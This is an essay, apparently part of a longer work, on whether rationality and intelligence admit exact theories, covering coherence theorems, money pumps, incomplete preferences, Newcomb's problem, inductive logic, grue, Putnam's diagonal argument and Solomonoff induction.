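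We can find out by writing harder tests of both abilities. If the correlation comes back, the old tests had become too easy. If models that excel at one of the new tests keep doing badly at the other, we have good reason to use two words, as we do for arm strength and grip strength. The scores of Astra and Sol alone don't show either problem. Their evaluators had to specify more exactly which system they were testing, or what it was supposed to do.

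### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest measuring generality instead of intelligence. They think tests of intelligence usually assume that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and that success comes from an underlying property called intelligence. They want to keep only the first assumption. In their simplest definition, a model's generality is its average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up.

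They illustrate this with robots that play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and also fails because, they say, no finite set of numbers could capture what all three sports require. But their definition allows the hidden property to be a list of numbers, so a list of skill scores, one for each sport, would qualify. Such a list would be a poor theory of athletic ability, so the better objection to a hidden property is that it may explain nothing.

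Dhar and colleagues add a second measure because an average can't distinguish a system that fails at the hardest tasks from one that fails at random. Let *p*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves, and let *m* be the average difficulty of its successes. They define its spread *S* by

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *m*)² *p*(*h*) d*h*,

and its generality as 1/*S*. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder gets 0.43. One that solves half the tasks at every level up to 8 gets 0.22, so the more reliable system counts as more general, as they intended. But a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets only 0.11, while one that gives up after difficulty 2 gets 1.2. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing systems with similar overall success.

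Measuring generality avoids the argument about whether a hidden cause exists, but it still depends on the choice of tasks, because someone has to decide how likely each task is to come up and how to measure its difficulty. Legg and Hutter had the same problem with the weights on their environments. The problem is easier for a company that knows what its customers will ask for.

### What a stable factor would show

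A factor that kept appearing would give us a criterion for comparing systems, but not a formal reduction of intelligence, because it would only describe how members of a group differ, not what intelligence is in every case. The only mind in a universe could be highly intelligent, but it would have no *g* score because there would be no other minds to compare it with.

A stable factor would still be important evidence if it appeared in systems with different designs and training, on independently written tests. Shared training would then be a poor explanation, and it would be more reasonable to look for a simple theory of what the systems had in common. Physicists had a similar agreement to explain among thermometers. The results so far come mostly from language models with similar designs and training, so they are better evidence about those models than about intelligence in general.

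Finding several factors would not rule out an exact theory either. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are three different quantities that no single score could replace, but one short equation relates them.

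## Do theorems about consistent choice settle what is rational?

Coherence looks like the easiest part of rationality to define exactly. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions on preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if maximising a single quantity. Several AI safety researchers have since argued that very capable agents will choose this way, because an agent that doesn't will waste things it values.

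### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A 70% chance of a week at the beach and a 30% chance of a week at home is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed week in the mountains.

The first condition, completeness, is that for any two lotteries you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if you like the beach at least as much as the mountains, and the mountains at least as much as home, then you like the beach at least as much as home. Independence requires that if you prefer the beach to the mountains, you also prefer a coin toss between the beach and Paris to a coin toss between the mountains and Paris, and likewise for any other probabilities. Continuity requires that no outcome is so good or bad that probabilities can't offset it. If you prefer the beach to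 the mountains and the mountains to home, you prefer a lottery between the beach and home to the mountains when the beach is likely enough, and you prefer the mountains when the beach is unlikely enough.

If Maria meets all four conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose we set the beach at 1 and home at 0. If she is indifferent between the mountains and a 70% chance of the beach (otherwise home), the mountains must be 0.7. We can now predict choices she has never faced. An even chance of the mountains or home is worth 0.35 to her, so she will prefer a 40% chance of the beach (otherwise home), which is worth 0.4. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

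These numbers summarise Maria's preferences but don't explain them. It would be circular to say that she prefers the mountains to home because they have more utility. The theorem also doesn't determine what she should like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes this point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings, and consistency alone can't show that pineapple tastes better than mushroom.

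The theorem also doesn't give her a reason to obey the axioms, which many people break. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. He also asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the second. The two problems differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the certain million should therefore also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. The theorem proves that people who choose otherwise aren't maximising expected utility, but it takes a further argument to show that they are making a mistake.

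### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument for the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. You are offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, for the much higher pay. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, you prefer the full professorship to the associate post. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. If you switch to assistant, then to associate, then back to full professor, you end up with your original contract and $60 less.

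If you know about all three offers in advance, you can avoid this. You would pay to go from associate back to full professor, so accepting the associate post would return you to your original job with less money. You would rather remain an assistant, so you stop after the first change, with a job you prefer to the original one.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving you with the full professorship. If you refuse, he offers a free swap for the associate post, and if you refuse that too, a free swap for the assistant post. You would accept the last offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave you with the assistant post, and you prefer the associate post, so you would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first offer would leave you with the associate post, and you prefer the full professorship even after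 paying $20. In this version, you pay because you foresee your later choices, although you could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Most people will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck, so your preferences are irrational if they would make you pay in some possible situation. This reply is reasonable if we want to know what rationality requires, but to predict how a person or a machine will behave, we need to know how often they will face offers like these.

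### The egg and the album

Completeness is much harder to defend than the ban on cycles. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may not prefer either, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, as most people are, will prefer one as soon as a dollar is added to it. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such a small improvement a preferential gap, and completeness forbids these gaps.

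Gaps in your preferences seem to make you exploitable. Suppose you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but can't compare either with the album. If you start with the egg and the dollar, your preferences allow you to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. You would then have lost a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's solution is to refuse anything worse than an option you have already given up. Once you have given up the egg with a dollar, you won't accept the egg alone, so you keep the album. This rule never makes you take something you like less. It could do so here only if you preferred the egg to the album, but then you would also have preferred the egg with a dollar to the album and would not have made the first swap.

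Suppose you turn down $50 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and a collector of old tickets offers you $40 for it. Under the original rule you would have to refuse, because $40 is worse than the $50 you turned down. After a commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* raised a problem of this type, Thornley limited the rule to cases where you have learned nothing new since turning down the better option.

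He used the example to attack the common claim that theorems prove any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse than it could have had. None of the theorems people cite shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The "Dutch book" results, which show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose, don't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness. Several commenters objected to his title because they would call all of these coherence theorems. They can use the phrase that way, but his point about what the theorems prove seems correct.

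Yudkowsky was not persuaded and, according to *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, asked for "an example of something the agent actually does" that is incoherent without being wasteful. Otherwise, he thought, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which never wastes anything because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. He also repeated his abstract case of A, B and a slightly worse version of A.

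Suppose two collectors use copies of the same trading program. The first copy starts with an egg, swaps it for an album, and then refuses to swap back for the egg and a dollar. The second starts with an album, swaps it for an egg, and then refuses to swap back for the album and a dollar. No single ranking of eggs, albums and dollars fits both copies, because the first gave up an egg for an album and the second gave up an album for an egg. Yet neither collector ends up with something worse than they could have had.

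It matters that there are two collectors. If one person owned both the egg and the album and used both copies, she would finish with an egg and an album when she could have had both plus two dollars. To prevent this, the program would have to apply Thornley's rule to all her trades together. So an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid waste, but it may need a good memory and a lot of foresight. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* offers a different example, a scientist who looks for alien life but can't rank the possible outcomes. This example is less convincing, because someone who values the search for its own sake can have a coherent utility function.

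### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson has a stronger argument, in which your preferences seem to force you to lose. You own the egg, and a dealer makes you up to four offers. In the first, he goes away if you pay him $1, and in the second, he goes away if you pay him $2. The third is a free swap of the egg for the album, and the fourth is the same swap with a $1 charge.

At the fourth offer, nothing in your preferences rules out accepting, so you might end up with the album and a dollar less. Gustafsson thinks you should guard against this by taking the album at the third offer, when it is free. At the second offer, you are then choosing between the album and the egg with $2 less, and could go either way. Refusing the first offer is therefore risky, because you might end up paying $2 for the egg, and you don't prefer either possible result to paying $1 for it. So you pay the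 dollar, although you could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

One possible reply is that you should refuse all four. Someone who follows Thornley's rule can do this because she knows she won't later accept anything worse than what she has passed up. Gustafsson objects that only the options still available should affect a choice. He considers anything you have already passed up a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket for a film you aren't enjoying.

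The comparison with sunk costs seems imperfect. People who sit through a bad film because they paid for it lose an evening they would rather have spent elsewhere. But someone who remembers giving up A-plus, and so keeps the album, loses nothing by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Gustafsson could say that her memory still gives her no reason to favour the album at that moment. That may be true, but when our preferences leave a choice open, we have to settle it somehow, and a method that prevents losses is better than tossing a coin.

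Thornley adds that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is meant to predict what advanced systems will do. Even if considering past options were irrational, a machine could still do it, and would have good reason to if this protected it from losses.

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble without any trading. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box seems better, because it gives you the same chances of the egg and the album with a dollar added to each. But you have no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, or between the album with a dollar and the egg. So you can be certain that, if you saw inside both boxes, you would not prefer the left one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss cases of this type in *Stochastic Dominance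 for Incomplete Preferences* and argue that you should still prefer the left box. They seem to be right, and someone with preferential gaps can accept this, but it shows that such people need extra principles for dealing with risk.

### Would the gaps fill in?

Another reply to Thornley is that an agent with gaps would have reasons to get rid of them. The AI researcher John Wentworth used to think that a group of people could sensibly have incomplete preferences, until Nate Soares of MIRI changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows:

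| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which would leave them both better off.

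John and David could make a deal before any offers arrive. John would sometimes allow the change from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David would sometimes allow the change from anchovy to pepperoni. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. If the deal moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 on average. When both promises apply, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their joint preferences no longer have gaps.

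Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that this works only because John and David follow a short-sighted rule of rejecting any topping that either likes less than the one they have. He had already pointed out a weakness in that rule. An egg owner who trades only for things she prefers will refuse the album, and so miss the chance to swap it for an egg and a dollar. If John and David knew which offers were coming, they could plan the whole route without settling how anchovy compares with the others. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument needs more work. For example, the friends might disagree about which offers are likely, and then there might be no deal of this type that appeals to both.

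Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalizes Thornley's rule. An agent considers whole plans and picks one that isn't worse than any plan it could have followed, including plans that are no longer possible. Petersen proves that this prevents avoidable losses, even under uncertainty. He also asks whether the agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, and proves limits on how far this can go when the agent doesn't know what choices are coming. If no new options appear, it doesn't happen even partly.

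He compares agents that do know to a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this makes the agent settle its preferences at the start instead of gradually. The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a preference. If we watch one mule walk to the hay, its behaviour fits a preference for hay, but if we watch a hundred such mules, we will see some go to the water. This difference probably matters to someone designing such agents, though it may not matter to someone dealing with only one.

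### Any behaviour maximises something

Anyone making the argument from waste also has to specify what preferences are about. In a 2018 post, Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if every history in which it twitches whenever it can has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Similarly, the professor who paid $60 to return to her first contract is coherent if she wanted to spend the afternoon paying the dean.

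So the axioms don't rule out any behaviour until we limit what the agent can care about. Thornley gives the example of someone who pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If she cares about flavours, she is wasting money and will probably stop when she notices, but if she enjoys this particular sequence of trades, she has no reason to stop. We can predict what she will do only if we know something about what she wants.

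Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference. Having a full professorship for $20 less is different from having one at the normal price, but he thinks it would be irrational to care whether you could have kept it for free. This gives the axioms content, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Coherence then loses its supposed advantage, which was that it depended only on the form of someone's preferences.

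With people, we can usually supply the limit from experience, because we know they care about jobs, money and ice cream. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the threat of waste still pushes agents towards consistently pursuing goals. That seems right for an agent that already cares about things like money, because it does better by its own standards when it stops paying for trades that lead back to where it started. But the argument doesn't show that a machine will care about such things, and Shah's robot has no reason to change.

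### Newcomb's problem

Even if we accept all four axioms and agree on what the agent wants, we still need to know how likely each outcome is if the agent takes each option, and people can disagree about what this means. The best-known example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

You are looking at two boxes, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time about people like you, put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Suppose that your utility is the amount of money you get.

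If you take one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor predicted it, so your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, there is a 99% chance of getting only $1,000 and a 1% chance of getting $1,001,000, so your expected payoff is $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. Taking one box therefore looks far better.

But the predictor either put the money in the box yesterday or didn't, and your choice can't change that. If *q* is your probability that the money is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

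Followers of evidential decision theory take one box. They judge an option by how good the outcome is likely to be given that they choose it, and choosing one box is excellent evidence that the million is there. Followers of causal decision theory take both, because they count only what their choice would bring about. The two groups can agree on every axiom and still disagree about which lottery each option amounts to, because the axioms don't cover this. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved a version of the expected-utility theorem that is general enough for both theories.

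In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory. Its followers ask what would happen if their way of making decisions led to a particular answer. If the predictor works by modelling how you reason, you and the model will nearly always reach the same answer, just as two calculators both show 12 for 5 + 7. So if your reasoning leads you to take one box, the model's almost certainly led to the same choice, and the million is there.

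Functional and evidential decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about two variations on it. In the first, the predictor ignores how you reason and puts $1 million in the opaque box if you have a gene that nearly all one-boxers have and nearly all two-boxers lack. In the second, both boxes are transparent, and you can see $1 million in one and $1,000 in the other. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you can see the million.

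| Theory | Original problem | Prediction from a gene | Million visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | One box | Both |
| Causal | Both | Both | Both |
| Functional | One box | Both | One box |

In the gene case, an evidential theorist takes one box as long as her choice is still evidence that she has the gene. A functional theorist takes both boxes because she sees no connection between the gene and her reasoning. When the million is visible, an evidential theorist takes the extra $1,000 because she learns nothing more about the million from her choice. A functional theorist leaves the $1,000 because people who reason that way are the ones who find the million.

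One-boxers point out that they end up richer. A hundred of them can expect about $99 million in total, while a hundred two-boxers can expect about $1.1 million. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to have as much money as possible would always tell you to take both. On this view, the two-boxers did as well as they could, because the opaque box was empty for nearly all of them.

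Oddly, causal decision theory can also recommend becoming someone who violates it. Suppose the predictor will make her prediction tomorrow, and you can take a pill today that will make you choose one box. Taking the pill would cause her to put in the million, so a causal theorist should take it. The theorist can answer that the best choice and the best character to have are different. For example, being known as someone who always takes revenge can benefit you, even though each act of revenge harms you.

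### Three readings of the disagreement

One of these theories may be right, but no experiment could show which, because everyone agrees about what each type of agent will earn. Each theory has a case that its defenders find awkward. A causal theorist would pay for the pill. An evidential theorist gives up $1,000 because of a gene that she already has or lacks. A functional theorist turns down $1,000 even when she can see the million beside it. She also needs to say what would follow if a fixed way of reasoning gave an answer it doesn't give, which is like asking what else would be true if 5 + 7 were 13. There is no generally accepted account of how to do this.

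Wei Dai, whose ideas from 2009 helped lead to functional decision theory, wrote in 2023 that this line of work shows decision theory to be more puzzling than people had realised. Philosophers also disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

A second reading is that "rational" combines two standards, just as "strong" can refer to grip or arm strength, and a person may have one without the other. One standard is to do what will cause the best results. The other is to choose the act that would lead people to expect the best results if they knew you had chosen it. In ordinary life these nearly always agree. Once you have seen the forecast, your decision to take an umbrella is no further evidence about whether it will rain, so both standards give the same advice. They differ only when something else depends on how you decide,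 such as what a good predictor has predicted you will do.

Nozick later defended something like this reading. He noticed that people's answers change with the amount in the transparent box. Many who would take both boxes for an extra $1,000 would leave an extra $1, and many one-boxers would take both if the transparent box held $900,000. He concluded that both standards have some force, and proposed weighing them against each other. Let *t* be the amount in the transparent box and *w* the weight on the evidential standard, with the rest on the causal one. By the evidential standard, one box is better by $980,000 − *t*. By the causal standard, it is worse by *t*. The weighted total favours one box when

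*t* < $980,000 × *w*.

Someone who weights the standards equally would leave any amount under $490,000. Someone who gives the evidential standard a weight of 0.001 would take both boxes for $1,000 but leave $1. This fits the way many people's answers shift, but the theory doesn't determine what *w* should be.

The third reading is that there is no fact about which choice is rational. Ben Garfinkel discussed this in his 2019 post "Realism and Rationality". He used "realism" for the view that there are facts about what people should do, which is different from Ngo's view that intelligence has a simple theory. Garfinkel observed that many people in the community around MIRI reject such facts, yet still argue about which decision theory is correct. He thought rejecting realism would require them to give up more than they recognised. If there are no facts about what people should do, there is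 no fact about whether they should take one box or two, and much of the argument about decision theory needs restating.

Wei Dai had included a similar possibility in a 2014 list of views about ethics. There might be no facts about what is rational if no decision theory does better than all the others in every situation and there is no agreed way to decide which one is best overall.

"No fact of the matter" could mean two things, which philosophers have distinguished in the case of preferences. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law. Her preferences may be incomplete, so that neither career is at least as good as the other for her. Or they may be indeterminate, so that there is no definite answer to whether one is at least as good as the other, just as there may be no definite answer to whether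 a man of middling height is tall. Similarly, perhaps neither choice in Newcomb's problem is better, and you could reasonably make either. Or perhaps one is better, but it is indefinite which. The choices don't seem equally good, because if they were, an extra dollar for one-boxers would make one-boxing better, and few two-boxers would be persuaded by that.

The second reading explains the most. It explains why people agree about umbrellas, why they keep arguing about the boxes, and why their answers change with the money. But it doesn't rule out the other readings. Someone who accepts that there are two standards can still ask which standard to follow when she faces the boxes. We can tell her that taking one box is better evidence that she will get a fortune, that taking both would get her $1,000 more, and that it would have been better to be a one-boxer yesterday. A realist like the one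 Garfinkel describes thinks there is a further fact about what she should do. Nobody has shown that there isn't, but it is hard to say what would count as discovering it.

People who build decision-making machines can ask a narrower question about which kind of agent will earn the most, and it has an answer once they specify the situations the agent will face. A machine that meets Newcomb's predictor every day should take one box. But if a billionaire gave $1 million to every follower of causal decision theory, those followers would end up richer. To find the best theory overall, the builders would have to decide how much weight to give each situation, the same difficulty Legg and Hutter had with their environments.

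## Is there one correct method for learning from evidence?

Expected utility theory requires probabilities. If Maria thinks there is a 40% chance of rain at the beach, she can use the theory to decide whether to go, but not to check whether 40% is the right figure. Bayesian updating is the standard account of how evidence should change such figures. For about eighty years, philosophers and mathematicians have tried to turn it into a complete method of learning that would take any evidence and return the right degree of confidence in any prediction.

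### Where the starting numbers come from

A box contains nine fair coins and one coin with two heads. You draw a coin at random and toss it three times, and it lands heads every time. A two-headed coin was certain to do this, while a fair one had a 1/8 chance. Bayes' rule tells you to multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The probability that you are holding the two-headed coin rises from 0.1 to

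(0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8) ≈ 0.47.

The contents of the box determined the starting probability, or prior. But suppose the coin came from a friend's pocket. Priya knows that he likes practical jokes and starts with a 1 in 10 chance that the coin is two-headed, while Dan starts at 1 in 1,000. After three heads, Priya is at 47% and Dan is at 0.8%. After ten, she is at 99% and he is at 51%, though both have followed the rule correctly. After twenty heads, Dan would reach 99.9%. Evidence can bring people's estimates closer together in this way, but only if they give the true hypothesis a starting probability above zero, because under the rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

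Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that Bayesians usually take rationality to require coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes' rule, but not any particular prior. Ngo's list of realist beliefs includes the idea that a body of evidence supports one objectively right degree of confidence. That could be true only if there were also a right prior.

### Carnap's logic and Goodman's "grue"

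Carnap hoped logic could supply the starting point. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he described the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical relation between two sentences. Finding that degree would then be more like checking a proof than making a guess.

Suppose three marbles are each red or blue, and the first two turn out to be red. The obvious neutral starting point is to treat all eight possible colour sequences as equally likely. Red-red-red and red-red-blue then remain equally likely, so the first two marbles provide no evidence about the third. Carnap preferred to treat each possible *number* of red marbles as equally likely, and to divide that number's probability equally among its possible orders. Red-red-red then has probability 1/4, while red-red-blue has only 1/12, because two reds and a blue can occur in three orders. After two reds, the probability that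 the third marble is red is therefore 3/4. In general, after *s* reds among *n* marbles, the probability that the next is red is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This seems more sensible, but logic doesn't require it. In 1952 Carnap himself described a whole family of methods, which for two colours give

(*s* + *λ*/2)/(*n* + *λ*),

where *λ* measures how slowly the method responds to evidence. Setting *λ* at 2 gives the previous rule. If *λ* is 20, two red marbles raise the probability of a third only to 0.55, and if *λ* is 0, they make it certain. Someone still has to choose *λ*.

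Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) gives Goodman's definition of "grue" with a cut-off date of 2000, which we can move to 2100. Something is grue if it is green and first observed before 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. If we have seen 98 emeralds, Carnap's first rule gives a probability of 99/100 that the next is green and also 99/100 that it is grue. These can't both be right for an emerald first observed in 2101, because it would have to be blue to be grue.

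On this definition no emerald ever changes colour, so the objection that stones don't suddenly turn blue fails. Carnap wanted to exclude words like "grue" because they mention a date. But if we also define "bleen" by swapping the two colours, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could say that "green" is the word that mentions a date, because it means grue if first observed before 2100 and bleen otherwise. The good inference and the bad one have the same form, so we can't tell from their form alone which to trust.

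Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, the idea that we should trust "green" because people have often used it in successful predictions, while "grue" has no such record. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, notes that philosophers have paid this answer surprisingly little attention. Entrenchment describes our habits well, but it makes good reasoning depend on the history of a language. *The New Riddle of Induction: Neutral and Relative Perspectives on Color* argues instead that some perspectives on colour are neutral, and that we can be fairly confident ours is one of them. This argument has some merit, since a machine that sorts stones into green and blue needs only a light sensor, while one that sorts them into grue and bleen also needs a clock. But that is a fact about light and sensors, and Carnap wanted a rule that didn't depend on such facts.

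### Putnam's diagonal argument

In *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, Hilary Putnam had tried to help Carnap by addressing the complaint that Carnap's measures worked only for very simple languages. But in 1963 he argued that Carnap's whole project was bound to fail. He treated a system of inductive logic as a design for a learning machine, and asked whether there could be a "cleverest possible" one. He thought such a machine should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry out its method, but he proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

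Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses that the next symbol will be whichever has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence that makes every guess wrong by always writing the symbol it doesn't guess.

| Sequence so far | Guess | What we write |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A small child would soon see the pattern, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

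We could repair the predictor so that it expects 1, 0, 1, 0, ... until it sees an exception, and then goes back to counting. But the same procedure now produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which defeats the repaired version. Any other computable method has a similar weakness, including one that gives probabilities instead of guesses. At each step, we run the method on the sequence so far. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, we write 0, and otherwise we write 1. The method therefore never gives the next symbol more than an even chance. A computer that can run the method can also produce this sequence, so the sequence is a computable pattern that the method never learns.

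Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this argument doesn't give patternless sequences the same weight as simple ones. But it relies on a sequence built to make the predictor fail. A weather forecaster can reasonably assume that the weather isn't produced this way, but someone playing a guessing game against an opponent who has a copy of her program can't assume the same about the opponent's moves.

Carnap answered that a method need not learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg reports in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that Carnap wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This would exclude one of Putnam's examples, in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. His restriction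 avoids the contradiction, because a computable method can learn every repeating pattern. But if a row of lights came on at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, many people would soon predict 17, so a method that could never learn this pattern would lack an ability that people have.

Putnam thought scientists do better than any such machine because they invent theories. In the method he recommended, people propose hypotheses over time, and we predict with the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, we will eventually adopt it and never give it up. Sterkenburg replies that this method is in the same position as a Bayesian one. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole procedure is computable, so the diagonal argument applies to it. If people supply them, the method depends on their ability to invent hypotheses, which a Bayesian could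 use too.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method, which AIXI uses, is the best candidate for a universal learner. It considers every computer program that might be producing the data and gives shorter programs more weight. We can picture this by feeding coin tosses to a universal Turing machine. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. We predict the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations.

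The method comes with a guarantee, which is easiest to see with a short list of weather forecasters. Each day, a forecaster gets a penalty of one bit if she gave the actual weather a probability of 1/2, two bits if she gave it 1/4, and zero if she was certain and right. Suppose we combine eight forecasters, starting with equal weights and using Bayes' rule to give more weight to those who do well. The combination gives any run of weather at least 1/8 of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. Its total penalty can therefore exceed hers by at most three bits, however long we keep score.

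Solomonoff's list contains every computable predictor, and the same reasoning applies. If a predictor has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, Solomonoff's method can do worse than it by at most 20 bits in total. If this predictor gets a pattern exactly right, Solomonoff's method will give the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, because each time uses up at least one of those 20 bits. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach hoped to defend induction by showing that it succeeds if any method does, and this guarantee comes close to that.

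Sterkenburg doubts the common claim that the method justifies Occam's razor, because the method is reliable due to giving every computable hypothesis some weight. If we rearranged the weights so that some complicated programs got more than simple ones, it would still learn every computable pattern, though it would learn some more slowly and others faster.

The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, as the Legg-Hutter measure does, though changing the machine alters the length of a sequence's shortest program by at most a constant. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, this constant becomes negligible compared with the sequence's length. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like.

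The "grue" example shows how the choice of machine could matter. Suppose that on one machine the program for "all emeralds are green" has 10 bits and the one for "all emeralds are grue" has 30. Green starts with an advantage of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. On a machine whose basic instructions include "grue" and "bleen", grue could start with the advantage instead. Both hypotheses fit every emerald found before 2100, so none of those emeralds will change the odds. Until then, someone using the second machine would confidently predict that emeralds first found from 2100 onward will be blue. They would soon correct the mistake once 2100 arrived.

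### Does it escape Putnam's argument?

Solomonoff's method learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument no computer can carry it out. Leonid Levin's version, which he made rigorous around 1970, seems to offer a way around this by enlarging the class of methods to include some that a computer can only approximate. As the computer runs more programs for longer, it finds more of them that produce the sequence, so its estimate of the sequence's probability rises towards the true value, though there may be no way to tell how close the estimate is. This larger class contains a method that does almost as well as any other member. The class resembles Turing's class of machines, which includes programs that run forever and so avoids the trick used to construct a computable function that isn't primitive recursive.

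Sterkenburg objects that we need predictions, and a prediction is a ratio. To find the probability that the next symbol is 1, we divide the probability of the sequence with a 1 added by the probability of the sequence so far. More computing can only raise our estimates of these two probabilities, but it can raise or lower the prediction. Suppose our first estimates are 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a prediction of 0.5. With more computing they might rise to 0.12 and 0.3, which gives 0.4, and later to 0.25 and 0.4, which gives about 0.63.

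Sterkenburg proves that no cleverer way of computing would solve this. Suppose a computer could produce estimates of the predictions themselves that only went up. We write 1s until the estimates show that the method gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless string of 1s is a computable pattern. Then we write a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method gives each of these 0s a probability below 1/2, however many it has seen. This contradicts the fact that the method learns every computable pattern. Enlarging the class again to include methods whose estimates go up and down before settling doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument applies to the larger class. Sterkenburg concludes in a 2018 paper that the strategy "still succumbs to diagonalization".

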